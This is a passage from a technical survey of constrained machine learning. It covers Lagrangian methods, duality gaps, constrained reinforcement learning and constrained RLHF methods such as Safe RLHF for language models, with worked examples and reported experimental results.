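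Suppose the two assistants above have helpfulness scores of 0.76 and 0.60, and the third call, at λ = 0.8, returns an assistant with a helpfulness score of 0.68 and a harm score of 0.15. An equal mixture of the three has a harm score of 0.17, which is over the limit. The linear programme drops the first assistant and uses the second with probability 5/9 and the third with probability 4/9. This mixture has a harm score of 0.1 and a helpfulness score of 0.636, compared with 0.60 for the only assistant that meets the limit by itself. The programme needs no further training, and its mixture is never worse on the training data than an equal mixture that meets the same limits.

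### Using the true constraint in only one place

In the adult income experiment in the previous section, the best results came from giving the learner a smooth substitute for a count and the outer loop the true count. Cotter and colleagues call this formulation the proxy-Lagrangian. Write g̃ᵢ for the smooth upper bound on gᵢ. The multiplier player chooses nonnegative weights λ₀, λ₁, …, λₘ that sum to 1, with λ₀ on the objective:

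model player minimises λ₀f(θ) + λ₁g̃₁(θ) + … + λₘg̃ₘ(θ)

multiplier player maximises λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ)

The multiplier player does best to put all the weight on the objective if the model meets every true constraint with slack, and on a violated constraint otherwise. A high weight λ₀ on the objective is therefore a sign that the model is feasible, so the returned mixture gives each round's model a probability proportional to that round's λ₀.

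The two players' payoffs are no longer exactly opposite, so the terms that cancelled in the earlier proof don't cancel here. There is also no known efficient algorithm for finding an exact equilibrium of such games in general. Cotter and colleagues show that a weaker kind of equilibrium is enough, provided that the multiplier player has low swap regret. Swap regret compares the player's choices with the best rule for replacing one choice with another, such as "whenever the weight was on the objective, put it on constraint 1", rather than with the best fixed choice.

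A case with two constraints shows why ordinary regret isn't enough. In half of the rounds, the multiplier player puts all the weight on the objective, and the model exceeds limit 1 by 0.1 and stays 0.1 below limit 2. In the other half, the player puts all the weight on constraint 2, and the model exceeds limit 2 by 0.1 and stays 0.1 below limit 1. No fixed choice would have earned the player more, so the player has no ordinary regret. But the returned mixture contains only the models from the first half, and all of them exceed limit 1.

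The exchange rule above detects this. Following it would have gained the multiplier player λ₀g₁(θ) in each round, so low swap regret keeps the average of λ₀g₁(θ) small. Dividing that average by the average of λ₀ gives the returned mixture's violation of constraint 1. With only one constraint, ordinary regret gives the same bound.

With swap regret, the bound on the number of rounds grows with (m + 1)·ln(m + 1), whereas the bound for the 2018 fairness reduction grows only with ln(m + 1). The guarantee on the objective is also weaker, because it compares the mixture with the best model that meets the stricter smooth constraints. In theory, the objective may therefore be no better than if both players used the smooth constraints. Any improvement comes from the larger set of models that meet the true constraints.

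### Experiments with mixtures and single models

In these experiments, Cotter and colleagues replaced the learner calls with gradient steps and stored 100 models from each run. On the adult income data, the linear programme reduced the mixture from 100 models to three and lowered the test error from 14.4 to 14.2 per cent, which matches the error without constraints. The test ratios for women and black people remained just short of the requirement. In classifying digits under four kinds of image corruption, the programme reduced the mixture to one model. Its test error was 1.6 to 1.7 per cent on each kind, compared with 2.0 to 2.2 per cent for the equal mixture, which includes poor models from early in training.

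The larger study, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, uses seven data sets to compare four ways of using the stored models: an equal mixture, a mixture of at most m + 1 models, the best single model and the last model. To find the "best" model, it ranks the models by error and again by largest violation, then picks the model whose worse rank is best. That model may still violate the constraints. The table gives test results on four of the data sets for models trained with the proxy-Lagrangian and swap regret. Each cell shows the error rate in per cent, then the largest violation in percentage points.

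| Task | No constraints | Equal mixture | At most m + 1 | Best single | Last single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), 4 constraints | 31.1 / 10.8 | 32.2 / 5.5 | 31.7 / 1.1 | 31.3 / 3.6 | 31.6 / 4.8 |
| Matching business listings, 19 constraints | 15.2 / 23.6 | 17.6 / 19.3 | 19.8 / 9.0 | 17.0 / 17.1 | 19.3 / 8.5 |
| Recognising map searches, 10 constraints | 31.0 / 3.2 | 30.2 / 2.0 | 30.0 / 1.8 | 30.0 / 1.8 | 30.0 / 1.9 |
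| Filtering search results, 11 constraints | 27.6 / 32.3 | 32.2 / 2.3 | 32.4 / 1.3 | 31.9 / 1.6 | 32.0 / 1.2 |

The best single model did at least as well as the small mixture on at least one of the two measures on all seven data sets. The two had identical results for map searches. The last model was worse than the best one on both measures on four data sets. On COMPAS, the error and violations oscillated from one iteration to the next. When both players used the smooth substitute on COMPAS, the last model's largest training violation was 12.8 points, compared with 11.5 points without constraints.

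The small mixture's violation may be low on the training data but not on new data. The linear programme uses up whatever slack the training data allow, so sampling error can easily make the mixture exceed a limit on new data. For business listings, the mixture's violation was zero on the training data and 9.0 points on the test data.

The experiments give only weak support for the more elaborate theory. Ordinary regret usually gave slightly lower test violations and slightly higher test errors than swap regret, and swap regret was clearly better on both only for the map searches. Using the true constraint in the outer loop generally helped on the training data, but the test results were mixed. For business listings, when both players used the substitute, the small mixture had a test error of 25.4 per cent and a violation of 2.8 points. It was less accurate than the proxy-Lagrangian version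 but closer to the limits. Cotter and colleagues recommend either the small mixture with swap regret or the simpler combination of ordinary regret and the best single model.

### Why large model families have small duality gaps

The cosine problem has a large duality gap because no available choice behaves like the average of the two endpoints. A large family of neural networks, however, may contain a model that behaves like the average of two others. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to bound the duality gap.

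Suppose first that every loss is convex in the model's output, as squared error is. Take a mixture and average its members' outputs on each input. By convexity, the averaged function has an expected loss no higher than the mixture's, for the objective and for every constraint. If some single model is within an average distance d of that function, its losses are higher by at most M·d, where M is the most a loss can change per unit of output. A single model can therefore come close to the mixture on every measure. Chamon and colleagues bound the duality gap by

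(1 + Λ*)·M·d

where Λ* is the sum of the optimal multipliers after tightening each limit by M·d. If Λ* is 10, M is 1 and d is 0.001, the gap is at most 0.011.

Counts and other non-convex losses need a different argument. The developer can divide the inputs into two sets and use one model on each, instead of drawing a model at random. If the division is fine enough, the combined model has the same average objective and constraint values as the mixture. This requires that no single input has positive probability, that there are finitely many labels, and that the function class includes models combined this way.

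Like the mixture, the spliced model satisfies the constraint only on average. Under a safety limit, it could behave badly on a fixed set of prompts, whereas the mixture would behave badly in a random share of conversations. Removing the randomness makes the behaviour repeatable and easier to test, but does not make the limit stricter.

### Why a small gap doesn't give a feasible model

When the duality gap is small, the optimal multipliers give nearly the right objective value, but the learner may still return an infeasible model at those multipliers. For example, minimizing −x over x between 0 and 1, with the limit x ≤ 0.5, is a convex problem with no gap, because the best feasible value and the best Lagrangian value are both −0.5. But at the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, every x has the same Lagrangian, so the learner may return x = 1 and violate the limit by 0.5. The learner always returns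 1 when λ is just below 1, and 0 when λ is just above it.

Chamon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at least one of the models that minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers is nearly optimal and nearly feasible, but the learner may return a different minimiser. They also show that the outer loop ends with a model whose Lagrangian value is close to the best constrained objective, though the model itself may be neither near-optimal nor feasible. Optimisation researchers call this the problem of primal recovery. Chamon and colleagues go back to an equal mixture of all the models to get a guarantee on both the objective and the constraints.

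Curvature in the objective helps by making the learner's answer unique and less sensitive to errors in the multiplier. If the objective is −x + (k/2)x², the answer is x = (1 − λ)/k, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. An error of 0.01 in the multiplier moves x by 0.1 when k = 0.1, but only by 0.01 when k = 1.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, extend this reasoning to neural networks. They compare any model that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers with the best feasible function in a larger, convex class. Every constraint value of the model is within

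M·[1 + (M/σ)·(β/μ₀)·(1 + Λ*)]·√(2m·(M·d/μ₀)·(1 + Λ*))

of that function's value. Here μ₀ is the least curvature of the objective and β the greatest curvature of any loss, both with respect to the model's outputs. σ measures how independent the constraints are, and Λ* is now the larger of the two sums of optimal multipliers, one for the models and one for the functions. Because the best function is feasible, the same expression limits the violation, without any randomisation.

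The bound on the violation shrinks only with the square root of d, whereas the bound on the duality gap shrinks in proportion to d. Suppose there is one constraint and M, σ, β, μ₀ and Λ* are all 1. With d = 0.01, the bound on the duality gap is 0.02, but the bound on the violation is 0.6. To guarantee a violation of at most 0.01, d would have to be about 0.000003. Stricter limits usually mean larger multipliers. Raising Λ* from 1 to 10 makes the bound on the violation about nine times as large. Reducing the objective's curvature μ₀ from 1 to 0.1 makes it 22 times as large.

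An inexact learner adds its error ρ under the square root. With the same constants, ρ = 0.01 alone allows a violation of 0.42. For a mixture, a larger R can reduce how much the learner's error adds to the violation, as the previous section showed.

### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

Nobody has a practical way to compute d for a given network. Approximation theorems guarantee that d falls below any chosen value once the network is large enough, but they don't show whether a particular network is large enough. The condition is also demanding, because every average of models in the family must be close to a model in the same family. Combining two networks side by side reproduces their average exactly, but the resulting network is about twice as large as either. A larger family also needs more data, so in the analysis of Chamon and colleagues, reducing d tends to increase the sampling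 error in both the objective and the constraints.

The curvature conditions are hard to satisfy together. In yes-or-no classification, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is strongly curved as a function of the predicted probability, but its slope grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. As a function of the network's raw score, its slope is bounded, but its curvature approaches zero as predictions become more confident. Keeping the predictions away from 0 and 1 satisfies both conditions, but makes d larger if good models need to be more confident. Limits on counts, such as approval rates, are neither convex nor smooth, so Elenter and colleagues' result does not cover them.

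Elenter and colleagues' experiments suggest that single models do much better than the bounds guarantee. They trained a two-layer network on the COMPAS data while limiting how much its predictions could change when only a person's recorded gender or race changed. After the accuracy settled, the model violated at least one constraint in 85 per cent of the iterations, and most individual constraints in 30 to 45 per cent. But the violations were small, and the last model had about the same accuracy and constraint values as the random mixture. With greater capacity, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten. They varied capacity by projecting the data onto fewer dimensions, which also removes information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of network size.

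Chamon and colleagues also kept single models in their experiments. One was a logistic classifier for COMPAS, constrained to predict reoffending in each racial group at a rate no more than 1 percentage point above the overall rate. Without the constraint, it predicted reoffending for 52.2 per cent of African-Americans in the test data and 38.4 per cent of people overall. With it, the African-American rate was 1.5 points above the overall rate, slightly over the limit, and accuracy was essentially unchanged.

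They also trained an image classifier with a limit on its loss under small adversarial changes to the images. An ordinarily trained classifier had a test accuracy of 85.4 per cent, which fell below 15 per cent under attack. The constrained classifier was considerably more robust, and it was more accurate on unaltered images than one trained only on attacked images. However, it needed two to five times as many passes through the data as adversarial training. In one run the multiplier rose above 200 early on and ended between 0 and 0.5, so no fixed coefficient would have reproduced that run.

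A developer can accept a particular model without any of these theorems by measuring every stored model's constraint values on new data and keeping the best one that meets the limits with some allowance for sampling error. In the cosine problem, however, this would select x = 0, with a score of 1, because the learner never returns the point that scores 0.8.

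## Reinforcement learning as the inner learner

A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a loan decision has no effect on which applicant comes next. A limit on the robot's behaviour therefore has to cover whole sequences of actions. The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step, the policy picks an action based on the current state. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. It also returns a reward and other measurements, such as the energy used or whether the robot hit something. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected totals for the other measurements satisfy the constraints.

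Many papers discount rewards from later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses 1 per cent of its value for each step of delay, so the discounted total cannot exceed the maximum total reward from about H = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 undiscounted steps.

The outer loop carries over easily because the totals are sums over steps. If r is the reward at one step and g₁, …, gₘ are the constrained measurements, the learner's task is to maximise the total of

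r − λ₁g₁ − … − λₘgₘ

For fixed multipliers, this is one number per step, the form of reward that ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms use. Any such algorithm can therefore supply the best response.

### A target set for long-run measurements

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, treat the reward as another measurement. At each step the environment returns a vector z, and a policy's long-run measurement z̄ is the expected discounted sum of these vectors. The task is to find a mixture of policies whose z̄ lies in a given convex target set. The set can be defined by separate limits, or it can have a curved boundary. For example, a developer can require the probabilities of visiting each square of a map to be within some distance of uniform.

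Their algorithm, APPROPO, minimises the distance between z̄ and the target set. Suppose first that the set is a cone, which means that it contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its points. The distance then equals

the maximum of λ·z̄ over all λ of length at most 1 with λ·x ≤ 0 for every x in the set

For example, suppose two measurements must each be at most 0 and the current mixture has z̄ = (0.3, −0.1). The allowed vectors λ have no negative entries, and the one that maximises λ·z̄ is (1, 0), which gives 0.3. This is the distance from z̄ to the nearest permitted point, (0, −0.1). Minimising the distance is therefore a game between a policy player and a multiplier player, and the learner's reward at each step is −λ·z.

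The outer loop uses three subroutines, which Miryoosefi and colleagues call oracles. The best-response oracle is the reinforcement-learning algorithm, which must return a policy whose total reward is within ρ of the highest achievable. The estimation oracle measures that policy's z̄ to within an error e, for example by averaging over many episodes. The projection oracle finds the point in the target set nearest to any given point. The loop needs this projection to keep λ within its allowed range.

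After T rounds, the mixture satisfies

distance ≤ smallest achievable distance + (B·H + e)/√T + ρ + 2e

where B is the largest possible length of z at a single step. As in the earlier bounds, more rounds shrink only the term with √T, so if ρ and e are both 0.01, a possible error of 0.03 remains. The estimation error counts twice because the proof swaps true measurements for estimated ones twice, once for the mixture and once for each round's best response.

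With B = 1 and H = 100, the shrinking term takes about 100 million rounds to fall to 0.01. But B·H can overestimate the largest possible long-run measurement. For example, a crash that ends the episode can happen only once, so its total never exceeds 1. If the whole vector z̄ had length at most 1, about 10,000 rounds would be enough.

The bound needs no feasibility margin, unlike the one Cotter and colleagues proved for the Lagrangian. But it has no multiplier bound R that can be raised to reduce the effect of learner error, so the full error carries over into the constraint violation.

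A limit such as "at most 0.2" doesn't define a cone. To handle any bounded convex set, the algorithm appends a constant measurement κ to every vector and works with the resulting cone. If κ is the length of the longest vector in the set divided by √(2δ), the distance to the original set is at most 1 + δ times the distance to the cone. For δ = 0.02, κ is five times the longest vector's length. A tighter approximation needs a larger κ, which increases the bound on the number of rounds.

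### A learner that can stop early

If the aim is only to reach the target set, the learner doesn't have to find the best policy. If some mixture of policies reaches the set, then λ·z̄ is at most 0 for that mixture, so at least one of its policies has a total reward −λ·z̄ of 0 or more. The learner can therefore stop as soon as it finds a policy with a reward of at least −ρ, and the same bound holds without its first term. Miryoosefi and colleagues call this weaker subroutine a positive-response oracle. If the learner doesn't find such a policy, the algorithm reports that the task is infeasible, although the learner may have missed a policy that exists.

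Estimating z̄ takes almost no extra work, because it uses episodes from the training run. The run tracks the average reward over its most recent episodes and stops when this passes the threshold, and those same episodes provide the estimate. The algorithm also stores every policy it has trained, along with its estimated z̄. For a new λ, it can use these estimates to compute each stored policy's reward without running the policy, and it trains a new one only if none of them passes the threshold. To maximise reward under constraints, a developer can run a binary search over the required reward, reusing the stored policies at each step.

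Miryoosefi and colleagues tested this version on a small grid in which a Mars rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. A random action replaces the chosen one 5 per cent of the time. The rover had to keep its discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2 and earn a reward of at least −0.17. They compared APPROPO with RCPO, which maximises reward while adjusting its multipliers during a single training run. Over 25 runs of each, both methods met the safety limit and reached similar rewards after about 8,000 steps in the environment. The comparison slightly favoured APPROPO, because the researchers set its reward target just below the reward that RCPO had reached.

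They then also required the visits to be within 0.12 of a uniform distribution over part of the grid, a constraint that RCPO cannot express. APPROPO found a policy with visibly more varied routes. The vector λ had 66 entries, compared with 8,704 parameters in the policy network, so updating it took very little computation.

### Learning from logged data

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) adapts the 2018 fairness reduction to a fixed set of logs from existing policies. No new policy can be tried during training, which makes the outer loop's measurement step much harder. A developer can measure a classifier's approval rate by running it on the training data, but a new driving policy would steer the car into situations that differ from those in the logs.

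Their learner is fitted Q iteration. It estimates the total future cost of each action in each state, assuming the cheapest possible behaviour afterwards. Each pass over the data computes a target for every logged step, equal to

immediate cost + discount factor × lowest current estimate among the actions available in the next state

and fits a regression model to these targets. After K passes, the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate in every state. The immediate cost is the objective's cost plus the constraint costs times their multipliers, so a change in the multipliers only changes the numbers that the regression has to fit. One learner call thus consists of K ordinary regressions.

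Le and colleagues introduce fitted Q evaluation to measure the objective and the constraints. It uses the same regressions, but replaces the lowest estimate with the estimate for the action that the evaluated policy would take. The outer loop then works as in the fairness reduction.

When the loop stops at an estimated gap of ω, the mixture's objective exceeds the optimum by at most ω plus an error from the limited data. The argument from the fairness reduction bounds the constraint violation by (range of the objective + ω)/R, plus a data error. The theorem as printed has a larger numerator that includes R times the largest constraint cost, so its bound would not go to zero as R grows.

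The data errors can be very large. They are proportional to the regression error times √β, where β measures how much more often some sequence of policies could reach a situation than that situation appears in the logs. With R = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound multiplies this product by about 12,600 for the objective and by 30 for the constraints. At 0.99, the factors are about 14 million and 1,000. The guarantee also assumes that β is finite and that the regression models can represent every function they must fit. In an environment that works like a combination lock, where only one sequence of actions succeeds, β can be arbitrarily large and learning can take exponentially many samples.

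The main experiment used a simulated racing car with camera images as input and 12 possible actions. The logs came from an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and contained about 1,500 drives and 94,000 recorded steps. The objective was to cover the track quickly. One constraint limited how often the car braked, and the other limited its distance from the centre of the lane. Each limit was about 75 per cent of the original agent's figure. The constraints conflict with the objective because a fast driver cuts corners and brakes often.

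The mixture violated the braking limit in the first few rounds, but then met both limits while driving about as well as an agent trained online without constraints. Le and colleagues also ran a grid search over fixed penalty weights, but only about 10 per cent of the resulting policies met both limits, and none of those trained with an alternative learner, least-squares policy iteration, did. The individual policies in the mixture almost always met the limits, so a developer could probably have deployed one of them alone.

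The result depended on the evaluation method. Fitted Q evaluation was much more accurate than three alternatives, including importance weighting, a common method that reweights each logged drive by how likely the new policy is to choose the same actions. If the new policy is deterministic, any drive that differs from it in even one action gets a weight of zero, and the drives here lasted up to 469 steps. Importance weighting therefore typically estimated the constraint cost as zero.

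### A task that no weighting of rewards can specify

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the learner's best responses may never include the required policy. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base.

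The solution is to choose between the two available actions with probability 1/2 in every state, which gives each place a third of the time. Now give the agent a reward of 1 at the base, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2:

| Multipliers | What the learner returns |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | A policy that returns to the base at every second step |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | A policy that stays in region 1 |
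| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | A policy that stays in region 2 |
| Both equal to 1 | Any policy, since every place pays the same |

The required policy is optimal only in the last case, where every other policy is also optimal. The duality gap is still zero, so the optimal multipliers again give the correct value, 1/3, but do not determine the solution.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be common. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained one often has only randomised solutions. When it does, the learner must have more than one optimal policy at the optimal multipliers.

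Their remedy is to make the multipliers an input to the policy and to keep updating them after training. During training, the learner sees many combinations of states and multipliers and learns a single policy that does well for all of them. No outer loop is necessary at this stage. During deployment, the multipliers change after every few steps:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η·(required share of time in region i − share in the last few steps))

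The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. When λ₁ rises above both 1 and λ₂, the agent stays in region 1 until it has caught up. The fixed policies have no such memory. A fixed schedule of base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2 would also meet the requirements without any randomness, but an agent that sees only its current location can't follow it.

If some policy meets the requirements with slack and the learner finds a best response for all multipliers, almost every run meets the requirements in the long run. The average reward then differs from the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size η. In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square area. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. This test had no reward to maximise, so it does not measure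 how close the method comes to the optimum.

### Switching during a run compared with a mixture

A mixture of policies can also solve the base-and-regions task on average. With probability 2/3, the agent draws a policy that returns it to the base every second step and otherwise picks a region at random. With probability 1/6 each, it draws the policy of staying in region 1 or the policy of staying in region 2. Averaged over many runs, the agent spends a third of its time in each place. But if it keeps the policy it drew, every run violates at least one requirement. Under the first policy, it spends only a quarter of its time in each region, and under either of the other two, it never visits one of the regions.

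Switching during the run avoids this and requires storing only one network, but the agent has to measure the constraints throughout deployment, and the guarantee covers only long-run averages. Such a guarantee suits a patrol, which can make up for missed visits, but is less suitable for a limit on collisions, since later safe driving doesn't undo a crash.

Continuing ordinary training during deployment would also make the policy switch, but more slowly. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues replaced the full best response with single gradient steps, λ₁ rose above 1 after about 382,000 rollouts of ten steps each, and the policy switched only after about 390,000. When the policy received the multipliers as an input, it switched immediately.

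If the states are few enough to list, a developer can instead turn the mixture into a single policy. Each policy has a table of how often each pair of state and action occurs. The reward and the constraints are linear in this table, and the average of several policies' tables is the table of some policy. That policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the frequency of the pair divided by the frequency of the state. In the mixture above, the agent stays in region 1 on half of its visits there, so the single policy stays with probability 1/2, which is the solution. Linearity in the table also explains why CMDPs have no duality gap even though their objectives are not convex in the policy. A developer can't write down the table if the states are camera images, because there are too many to list.

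### Guarantees for the final policy

Several papers from 2026 prove guarantees for the last policy that training produces. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outer loop and the black-box learner but adds a small bonus to the reward, equal to a weight τ times the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choices. Like curvature in the objective, the bonus makes the learner's best answer unique and less sensitive to errors in the multipliers.

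The bonus breaks the tie in the base-and-regions task. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every place gives the same reward, so the bonus alone determines the best policy. This is the most random policy, which chooses each action with probability 1/2, as the task requires.

A smaller τ brings the result closer to the true optimum but makes the policy more sensitive to the multipliers. Getting within ε of the optimum requires τ of order ε, which in turn requires multipliers accurate to about ε². After the last update, the algorithm calls the learner once more with the final multipliers and returns the resulting policy.

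The inner learner doesn't have to find an accurate best response in every round, because the multipliers move slowly and the previous policy is a good starting point for the next one. With k policy updates per round and an accurate solution to the first round's problem, the total number of updates grows as (1/ε)^(2 + 3/2ᵏ). The exponent is 3.5 for one update per round and 2.75 for two, and it approaches 2 as k increases.

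*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* uses a squared penalty instead of an entropy bonus. The reward then changes with how much the current policy violates each constraint, so, as in the cosine problem, this is no longer a plain reduction. One can still use policy-gradient methods such as PPO, since they can recompute the reward after each update.

Both papers assume that the environment is known or that accurate estimates of the policy's long-run totals are available. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has to explore an unknown environment. It combines the entropy bonus with deliberately optimistic estimates for actions with little data. The table compares how the work required grows with accuracy when the states can be listed and the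 policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the last column shows only relative growth.

| Method | Additional assumption | Growth of cost | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, accurate best responses | Feasibility margin | 1/ε² policy updates | 100 |
| Entropy bonus, one policy update per round | Feasibility margin, good starting policy | 1/ε³·⁵ policy updates | 3,200 |
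| Squared penalty | Episodes can start in any state | 1/ε⁶ policy updates | 1 million |
| Exploration, reusing all earlier episodes | Feasibility margin | 1/ε⁶ episodes | 1 million |
| Exploration, using only fresh episodes | Feasibility margin | 1/ε¹⁰ episodes | 10 billion |

All three papers extend their results to log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features. This takes further assumptions. For the entropy-bonus method, Lu and colleagues require the features to represent the learner's value estimates with an error of order ε⁴. Tran and colleagues allow a larger error, but it remains in their guarantee. They assume either that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, or that the value functions belong to a sufficiently simple class. The final policy's loss of reward and its violation are then at most ε plus a term proportional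 to

H^(5/3) × (policy approximation error)^(1/3) / (feasibility margin)^(1/3)

where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 10 steps, a margin of 1 and an approximation error of 0.001, this is 4.6 before constants, out of a maximum total reward of 10.

None of these theorems covers the neural networks that practitioners usually train, so the evidence for them is experimental. On robot-control tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, the squared-penalty method with PPO performed about as well as established constrained methods, including a version of PPO that adjusts its multipliers during training.

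## Language models: adjusting multipliers while the model trains

A chat assistant's training problem has the same form as the robot's, except that each episode consists of one prompt and one response. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the language model in training and π_ref for the reference model. With a reward model r for helpfulness and m cost models c₁, …, cₘ, the problem is:

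maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[cᵢ(x, y)] ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

The averages are taken over a set of prompts and π's responses to them. For fixed multipliers, this is ordinary RLHF with the reward r − Σλᵢcᵢ, so the formula behind DPO gives the exact solution, with probabilities proportional to π_ref·exp((r − Σλᵢcᵢ)/β). If β is 0.1 and two responses are equally helpful but one has a cost 0.2 higher, raising that cost's multiplier by 1 divides the odds of the higher-cost response by e², or about 7.4.

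In theory, a single policy can replace a mixture of language models, as with the frequency tables in the previous section. This policy averages the models' response probabilities, and its KL divergence from the reference model is no higher than the average of the models' divergences. However, a neural network can represent only some distributions over responses, so it may not be able to represent this one.

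### A few policy updates per multiplier update

Training a language model to completion for every multiplier value would take a lot of compute. A common shortcut is to use a single training run and have the outer loop change the multipliers after every few policy updates. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) compares this shortcut with methods that complete a training run for each multiplier value. The next section covers those methods.

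The earlier guarantees assume that the learner's answer in each round is within ρ of the best one for that round's multipliers. After a few PPO updates, the model may still reflect much older multipliers, and nobody can say how far it is from the best response. In a concave problem, the averages of both players' choices would still approach a saddle point, because small gradient steps are a no-regret method, but a neural network's objective isn't concave in its parameters. A guarantee for the average also wouldn't cover the model that the developer deploys, which is the last one rather than a mixture. Violations become harder to interpret too, since the multiplier may be too low or the model may not have had enough updates to adjust to it.

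For any learner, the multiplier's net rise still limits the average violation, much as it did for equality constraints. But this average includes the early models, which nobody will use.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues combined RLHF with a constrained reinforcement-learning method in 2023. They took their labelling scheme from *BeaverTails* (2023), which also describes an early run of PPO with an adjusted multiplier. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Separating the two questions raised agreement among annotators from 61.7 per cent for a single overall preference to 69.0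 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety.

The researchers ran the pipeline three times. In each round, they collected new responses and labels, trained a new reward model and cost model, and then ran PPO starting from the previous round's model, which also served as the reference model. From the second round on, they added prompts from their successful attacks on the latest model. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

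The multiplier follows a moving average of the cost model's scores:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

The logarithm keeps λ positive but makes small multipliers change slowly. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.083, but from 0.1 to only 0.1008. A multiplier that has shrunk while the model was safe therefore takes a long time to rise again.

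Dai and colleagues also divide the PPO loss by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce large policy updates. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent trained without normalised multipliers under the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. Its policy updates kept growing until its performance collapsed.

This division has a side effect in Safe RLHF, where raising the multiplier also holds the model closer to the reference model. Half of the KL penalty is attached to the reward and half to the cost, so after the division the penalty keeps a constant weight of β/2 while the weight on the reward falls to 1/(1 + λ). The KL weight relative to the reward is then β(1 + λ)/2. Safe RLHF uses β = 0.1, so this relative weight is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 9. The learner therefore no longer optimises the Lagrangian of a problem with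 a fixed β.

Over the three rounds, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points above the starting model's for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the final model in about 89 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

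These gains come from the whole pipeline, including the new data and the attacks, so they are weak evidence about the multiplier. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is better evidence. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the adjusted multiplier's results to be better. Dai and colleagues didn't test any weights between 1 and 2, so a weight in that range might have done as well.

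*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later applied the same multiplier update to multimodal models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors that replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Its own method trades off reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

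### Limits that stop over-optimisation

A constraint can also protect against flaws in the reward model. Past a certain point, human raters judge responses to be worse as their reward model scores rise, which researchers call over-optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this point the proxy point and use it as a constraint level in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

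They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. An average of other text metrics was used in place of human ratings. When PPO maximised either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. Because the rewards are correlated, the pair of reward values that gave the best evaluation score differed from the values at the two separate peaks.

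Moskovitz and colleagues tested three ways to use the proxy points as limits:

| Variant | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model | Each reward at least at its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted rewards | Each reward at most at its proxy point; limited KL divergence |

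The first two gave the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO, which maximises the same rewards it limits, was less stable. ξ-PPO also held up better than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long.

The limits have to be accurate, since setting them 10 per cent higher or lower reduced performance. Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. A search that adjusted the limits during a single run twice as long also worked well, though it sometimes settled on a local optimum. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reimplemented the approach with a single reward model based on a language model.

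Moskovitz and colleagues had to confine the multipliers to a fixed range and use little momentum in the updates to keep them stable. Otherwise, a multiplier could stay high long after the model had met its constraint.

### Why the model and the multiplier circle each other

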